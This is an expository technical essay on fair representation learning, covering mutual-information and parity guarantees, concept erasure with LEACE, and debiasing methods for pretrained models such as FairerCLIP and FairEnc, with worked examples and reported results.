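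The proof assumes that a code independent of $S$ can't depend on the sensitive features, which isn't quite true. In the coin example, an encoder that sees both the coin and the group could output $Y$ itself. This code uses the group but is independent of it, and keeps all the information about the label. Such exceptions are rather artificial, and a weaker version of the conclusion holds without the assumption. By the data processing inequality, a code can't contain more information about $Y$ than the original record, so removing information can't improve the best possible predictions on the same population.

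Jones and colleagues tested the argument with 660 training runs on five datasets of chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs. They compared ordinary training with methods that remove sensitive information. When the training and test data came from the same distribution, adversarial removal lowered accuracy or left it about the same for both groups, in every combination of dataset and attribute.

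They then added bias to the training data and tested on the original images. For patients in one group who had the disease, they blurred half of the images (presentation), deleted half of the records (prevalence) or changed half of the labels to "healthy" (annotation). Removal improved accuracy for the disadvantaged group when the bias was in presentation and the attribute was easy to detect in the images. It helped little with the other two kinds. When the attribute was hard to detect, removal substantially reduced accuracy for both groups, perhaps because the network could not separate the sensitive features from signs of the disease.

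These experiments used adversaries, so the trained networks probably still contained some sensitive information, and a code with $I(Z;S)=0$ might behave differently. Suppose a code shows only whether each person has a disease, and 40% of each group has it, so the code is independent of group. Suppose also that the records list 60% of the people with the disease in group B as healthy.

Suppose the records list the disease for everyone who has it in group A, but for only 40% of those who have it in group B. If the groups are equal in size, the records are correct for 70% of all people with the disease. A model trained on the code then predicts the disease for everyone who has it and for no one else. A model that also saw the group would predict "healthy" for everyone in group B, because most people with the disease there don't have it on record. Independence corrects the bias in this case.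 But if group B makes up 90% of the patients, the records are correct for only 46% of the people with the disease. The model trained on the code then predicts "healthy" for everyone and misses every case in both groups, although the parity gap is still zero.

### When parity is the right aim

Defenders of parity can point out that equalised odds depends on the recorded labels, which may be wrong. In the same example, 29% of the group B members recorded as healthy actually have the disease. A model that detects the disease perfectly would flag them all, so its false-positive rate, measured against the records, would be 29% in group B and 0% in the other group. An auditor checking equalised odds would therefore reject a perfect model that passes the parity check.

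Regulators may also look at parity. The 80% rule, for example, ignores labels. Shen and colleagues describe the rule as the standard for a useful guarantee. With $I(Z;S)=0$, every consumer who uses $Z$ alone would meet it, apart from chance variation in small samples.

The argument from biased records works only if the groups' true rates are similar. In the example, the records show the disease in 40% of one group and 16% of the other. If those figures were correct, parity would force the two groups' error rates to sum to at least 0.24. A hospital can't tell from the records alone whether the recorded difference is real, so it would need other evidence, such as a second diagnosis for a random sample of patients from each group.

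## Do these penalties work on large pretrained models?

Most data consumers now start from a large model that someone else has trained on text or images, rather than from a table of census records. They give the model a document or a photograph and work with the embedding it computes, which is a list of several hundred numbers. The theory still applies if we treat the embedding as the record $X$ and ask a producer to turn it into a fair $Z$.

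But the task is harder with large models. They usually compute embeddings without adding noise, so an embedding keeps nearly everything that the input revealed about $S$. The embedding of a face can reveal sex, age, whether the person wears glasses, and much else, and a producer rarely has labels for all of these. Some of the upper bounds on $I(Z;S)$ also become less reliable when embeddings carry this much information. Many consumers change the model before they use it.

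### When the consumer retrains the encoder

A limit on $I(Z;S)$ covers consumers who keep the encoder frozen, meaning that they leave its weights alone, and who use only its output. A consumer who fine-tunes the encoder trains it further on their own raw records. This replaces $Z$ with a new variable $Z'$, and the data processing inequality then gives only

$$I(Z';S) \le I(X;S)$$

which was true before the producer did anything.

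In the town with two postcodes, suppose the producer's encoder computes $z = \text{income} + w \times \text{postcode}$, and income doesn't depend on group or postcode. If training has set $w = 0$, the code is perfectly fair. An insurer then fine-tunes the encoder to predict claims, which are more common in North. Using the postcode improves the predictions, so training moves $w$ away from zero, and the code carries information about group again. A producer can prevent this by releasing only the codes and keeping the encoder and the records private. That doesn't work when a company uses a language model on its own applicants' documents, because the company already has the raw text.

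In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) modified RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, before fine-tuning it on tasks that included predicting people's occupations from more than 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. They subtracted the directions in the word embeddings that were most associated with gender, which weakened the model's links between occupations and "he" or "she". After fine-tuning, however, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise surgeons whose original biographies used "he" as those whose biographies used "she". Even when they subtracted 50 times the usual amount, the gender gaps across occupations correlated at 0.96 with those of the unmodified model.

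RoBERTa fine-tuned from random weights instead of pretrained ones showed a similar pattern of gaps, so most of the bias seems to have come from the fine-tuning data. But balancing the pronouns within each occupation in those data didn't remove the gaps.

The evidence from other studies is mixed. *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) reduced bias while fine-tuning a model on one task, then fine-tuned it again on another. Steed and colleagues cite it as evidence that reducing bias in the first round can help. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) found that weight changes that reduce stereotyping in base Llama and Mistral models also work when added to the instruction-tuned versions. According to *Bias after Prompting* (2025), a pretrained model's biases can also carry over to new tasks when the consumer only writes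 prompts.

The most favourable result comes from Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*. They trained models to give "women" and "men" similar probabilities as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty paying back a loan. They then used three modified models (Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Phi-3) to make predictions on Adult, German credit and census employment data, both as feature extractors and after fine-tuning. Fairness improved in most settings without a significant loss of accuracy. They chose the version to test by accuracy alone, so tuning for fairness can't explain the improvement. The German credit results add little, though, because the standard version of that dataset doesn't record sex properly.

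Neither Steed and colleagues nor Arzaghi and colleagues used MMD or mutual-information penalties, so their results are only indirect evidence about those penalties. The results do show that the effect of fine-tuning varies, so a producer who hands over the encoder would have to test each new use.

### An exact result for linear consumers

If the encoder stays frozen, a producer can get an exact guarantee by limiting which consumers the guarantee covers. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear score $a \cdot z + b$ predicts $S$ better than a constant under any convex loss if and only if the groups have the same average embedding. Convex losses include the one that logistic regression minimises.

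Half of the proof uses Jensen's inequality, which implies that replacing everyone's score with their group's average score can't increase the average loss. If the groups' averages are equal, everyone then has the same score, so some constant does at least as well as the original score.

The LEACE method equalises the averages with a formula:

$$r(x) = x - W^{+} P\, W\,(x - \mathbb{E}[X])$$

$W$ rescales the embeddings to have uncorrelated coordinates with variance one, $P$ projects onto the direction in which the groups' averages differ, and $W^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. For a two-valued attribute, the formula removes only one direction, even from a 768-dimensional embedding.

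Suppose an embedding has two coordinates with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5, and the groups' averages differ only in the first. Setting the first coordinate to zero for everyone would equalise the averages, with an average squared change of 1. LEACE instead replaces the first coordinate with half of the second, which is its best linear prediction from the second, and this reduces the average squared change to 0.75. *LEACE* proves that no other linear map with a constant shift can equalise the averages with a smaller average squared change.

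The guarantee covers average scores, so approval rates can still differ between groups when a lender applies a threshold. Suppose everyone in one group has a score of 0, while in the other group 99% of people have 0.01 and 1% have $-0.99$. Both averages are 0, so no linear function of the score predicts the group better than a constant. But a lender who approves everyone above 0.005 approves 99% of the second group and nobody in the first, a parity gap of 0.99. Real scores are unlikely to be this extreme. If both groups' scores were normally distributed with the same average, and one standard deviation was twice the other, the largest gap from a single threshold would be about 0.16. The method of Zemel and colleagues had the same weakness.

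### What LEACE leaves behind

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to the embeddings of CelebA photographs from four image models, for 85 task-attribute pairs. On the data used to fit LEACE, a logistic regression had an AUC of exactly 0.5 for the attribute, as the theorem requires. On photographs of new people, the average AUC of linear attackers ranged from 0.538 to 0.554 across the four models, and that of small neural networks ranged from 0.863 to 0.903.

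We can convert an AUC into a minimum parity gap. If the largest gap from any cut-off on a score is $J$, the AUC is at most $1 - (1-J)^2/2$, so

$$J \ge 1 - \sqrt{2(1-\text{AUC})}$$

An AUC of 0.863 therefore means that some decision rule has a gap of at least 0.48. For two groups of equal size, the embeddings would have to carry at least 0.12 nats of information about the attribute, 24 times the 0.005-nat limit that guarantees a gap of at most 0.1.

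He and colleagues also studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. The two are closely related: 88% of the images with a tube showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of the rest. A linear score with the same average in both groups can't reflect that difference without distorting the scores within the groups, so LEACE was expensive for linear consumers:

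| AUC | Original embeddings | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear consumer | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, best attacker | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Tube, best attacker, among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The last column is their own variant of LEACE. It equalises the average embeddings of images with and without a tube, separately for images with a collapsed lung and images without one, which is a linear form of equalised odds. This recovers most of the lost accuracy, but linear models that use the embeddings can still detect the tube through its association with the diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that, when the task and the attribute are related, no embedding can equalise these averages both overall and within each diagnosis and still have different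 averages for the two diagnoses. Parity and equalised odds conflict for the same reason.

An older method, which subtracts the difference between the groups' average embeddings from the embeddings of one group, did worse. Much of that difference came from the diagnosis, so the subtraction moved the images with a tube too far. Among images with the same diagnosis, a neural network could then detect the tube with an AUC 0.066 to 0.142 higher than from the original embeddings.

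### Kernel debiasing of CLIP

CLIP is a model that gives an image and a matching caption similar embeddings. To classify a photograph, a user compares its embedding with the embeddings of sentences that describe the possible answers. Dehdashtian, Wang and Boddeti (2024), in *FairerCLIP*, keep CLIP frozen and learn one map for the image embeddings and another for the text embeddings. Their outputs are $Z_I$ and $Z_T$, and training maximises

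$$\text{Dep}(Z_I,Y) - \tau_I\,\text{Dep}(Z_I,S) + \text{Dep}(Z_T,Y) - \tau_T\,\text{Dep}(Z_T,S) + \tau_z\,\text{Dep}(Z_I,Z_T)$$

The last term keeps images and captions aligned. When either map is fixed, the best choice of the other has an exact solution, so training alternates between the two. Training took 222 seconds on CelebA, while the competing methods took between 1,878 and 20,602 seconds.

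The dependence measure for the attribute is a version of HSIC:

$$\text{Dep}(Z,S) = \sum_j \sum_\beta \text{Cov}\big(Z_j, \beta(S)\big)^2$$

where $\beta$ runs over a set of functions of $S$. Dehdashtian and colleagues state that a value of zero implies independence. But the formula uses each coordinate $Z_j$ as it is, without any non-linear function of it. If $S$ has two values, every function of $S$ is a constant plus a multiple of $S$, so the measure is zero exactly when the two groups have the same average code. That is LEACE's condition again. The maps that produce $Z$ are non-linear, which gives training more ways to meet the condition and keep the codes useful, but a consumer with a non-linear model may still be able to recover $S$.

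Their main fairness test predicted high cheekbones on CelebA, with sex as the attribute and true labels for training. The gap is the difference in true-positive rates, in percentage points:

| Method, on the larger of two CLIP models | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP without further training | 48.8% | 2.8 |
| Linear classifier on CLIP embeddings | 84.8% | 14.0 |
| Contrastive Adapter, an earlier debiasing method | 83.6% | 6.3 |
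| FairerCLIP | 83.8% | 0.005 |

The reduction from 14 points is large, and accuracy fell by only one point. The exact figure of 0.005 means little, because sampling error alone would be about 0.25 points even if the test had used all of CelebA's roughly 200,000 photographs. The test covers only the label that the maps were trained to predict.

FairerCLIP can train without labels, which is useful because many attributes are never recorded. It uses CLIP's predictions of $Y$ and $S$ instead, and updates the predictions of $Y$ during training. For predicting blonde hair with the same CLIP model, this raised worst-group accuracy from 72.8% to 86.1%, about the same as with true labels. Dehdashtian and colleagues still used true values of $S$ in the validation data to choose the settings. Where CLIP predicts $S$ poorly, a code can be unrelated to the predicted values and still reveal the true ones.

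### A mutual-information penalty for eye scans

*FairEnc* (May 2026) went further and retrained CLIP's encoders, using 10,000 eye scans paired with clinical notes, to detect glaucoma. The sensitive attributes were race, gender, ethnicity and language. A language model rewrote each note without these details or with random ones, and training gave the different versions of a note similar embeddings. For the images, *FairEnc* combines an adversary with a mutual-information penalty. It tried CLUB for the penalty but settled on a simpler estimate:

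1. Training learns a dictionary of 64 vectors in the space of the image embeddings.
2. Each image gets 64 weights that add up to one, with larger weights on nearer vectors.
3. The penalty compares $\bar w$, the average weights in a batch of 32 images, with $\bar w_a$, the average weights in each group $a$:

$$\hat I = H(\bar w) - \sum_a P(a)\, H(\bar w_a)$$

This penalty closely resembles the 2013 method of Zemel and colleagues, with dictionary vectors in place of prototypes, and it too can be zero when the embeddings reveal the group. Picking a dictionary vector at random according to an image's weights processes $Z$, so, apart from sampling error, the estimate is a lower bound on $I(Z;S)$. *FairEnc* argues against minimising this kind of bound. The batches are also small, so a group that makes up 3% of patients has about one member in each.

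The next table gives the gaps averaged over the four attributes, in percentage points. The equalised-odds gap here is the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates.

| Training | Parity gap | Equalised-odds gap | AUC for glaucoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fairness measures | 7.1 | 10.5 | 68.4% |
| Mutual-information penalty only | 9.4 | 15.0 | 73.1% |
| Rewritten notes and adversary only | 7.0 | 14.1 | 75.0% |
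| All three, with CLUB as the penalty | 8.2 | 11.8 | 73.1% |
| All three, with the dictionary | 5.1 | 8.7 | 74.0% |

The full method had the smallest gaps and a higher AUC than CLIP. But the penalty alone had larger gaps than CLIP with no fairness measures, and even the full method had a larger parity gap than CLIP for ethnicity (7.3 points compared with 5.3). The comparison with CLUB is also uncertain, because each row averages only three runs and the results with CLUB varied widely. A stronger penalty did not reliably reduce the gap either. Halving the penalty's weight doubled the parity gap to 10.7 points, while cutting the weight to a tenth gave a gap of 7.7.

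Linear classifiers trained on *FairEnc*'s frozen image embeddings had an average parity gap of 5.8 points, compared with 6.9 for CLIP. *FairEnc* then tested such classifiers on 1,158 eye photographs from Egypt. The parity gap fell from 2.2 to 1.1 points for gender and from 4.2 to 1.9 for age, but AUC also fell, from 75.1% to 71.7%. The language model that rewrote the notes was told to remove or randomise age as well, so *FairEnc* isn't quite right to present age as an attribute that the training hadn't considered.

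### Narrow and exact, or broad and estimated

A producer of frozen embeddings has to choose between two guarantees. LEACE's condition is easy to check by comparing two averages, but it covers only linear scores. A limit on the true $I(Z;S)$ would cover every consumer, but the producer can only estimate $I(Z;S)$.

If a hospital keeps the embeddings on its own computers and lets partners fit only logistic regressions, LEACE may be enough, provided the hospital also checks decisions at the thresholds the partners use. The hospital would need plenty of data, because the error in the averages grows with the number of dimensions. In the X-ray study, only about 100 of the images available for fitting had a tube but no collapsed lung. If the hospital publishes the embeddings, anyone who downloads them can train a neural network. In that case, He and colleagues recommend either non-linear erasure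 or access restrictions and data use agreements.

A producer could also sort the embeddings into a small number of cells and certify them by counting the members of each group in each cell, as FARE does with census records. The certificate would cover non-linear consumers and wouldn't require estimating mutual information. But reducing each embedding to one of, say, 50 cells would lose most of the detail that makes it useful for so many tasks.
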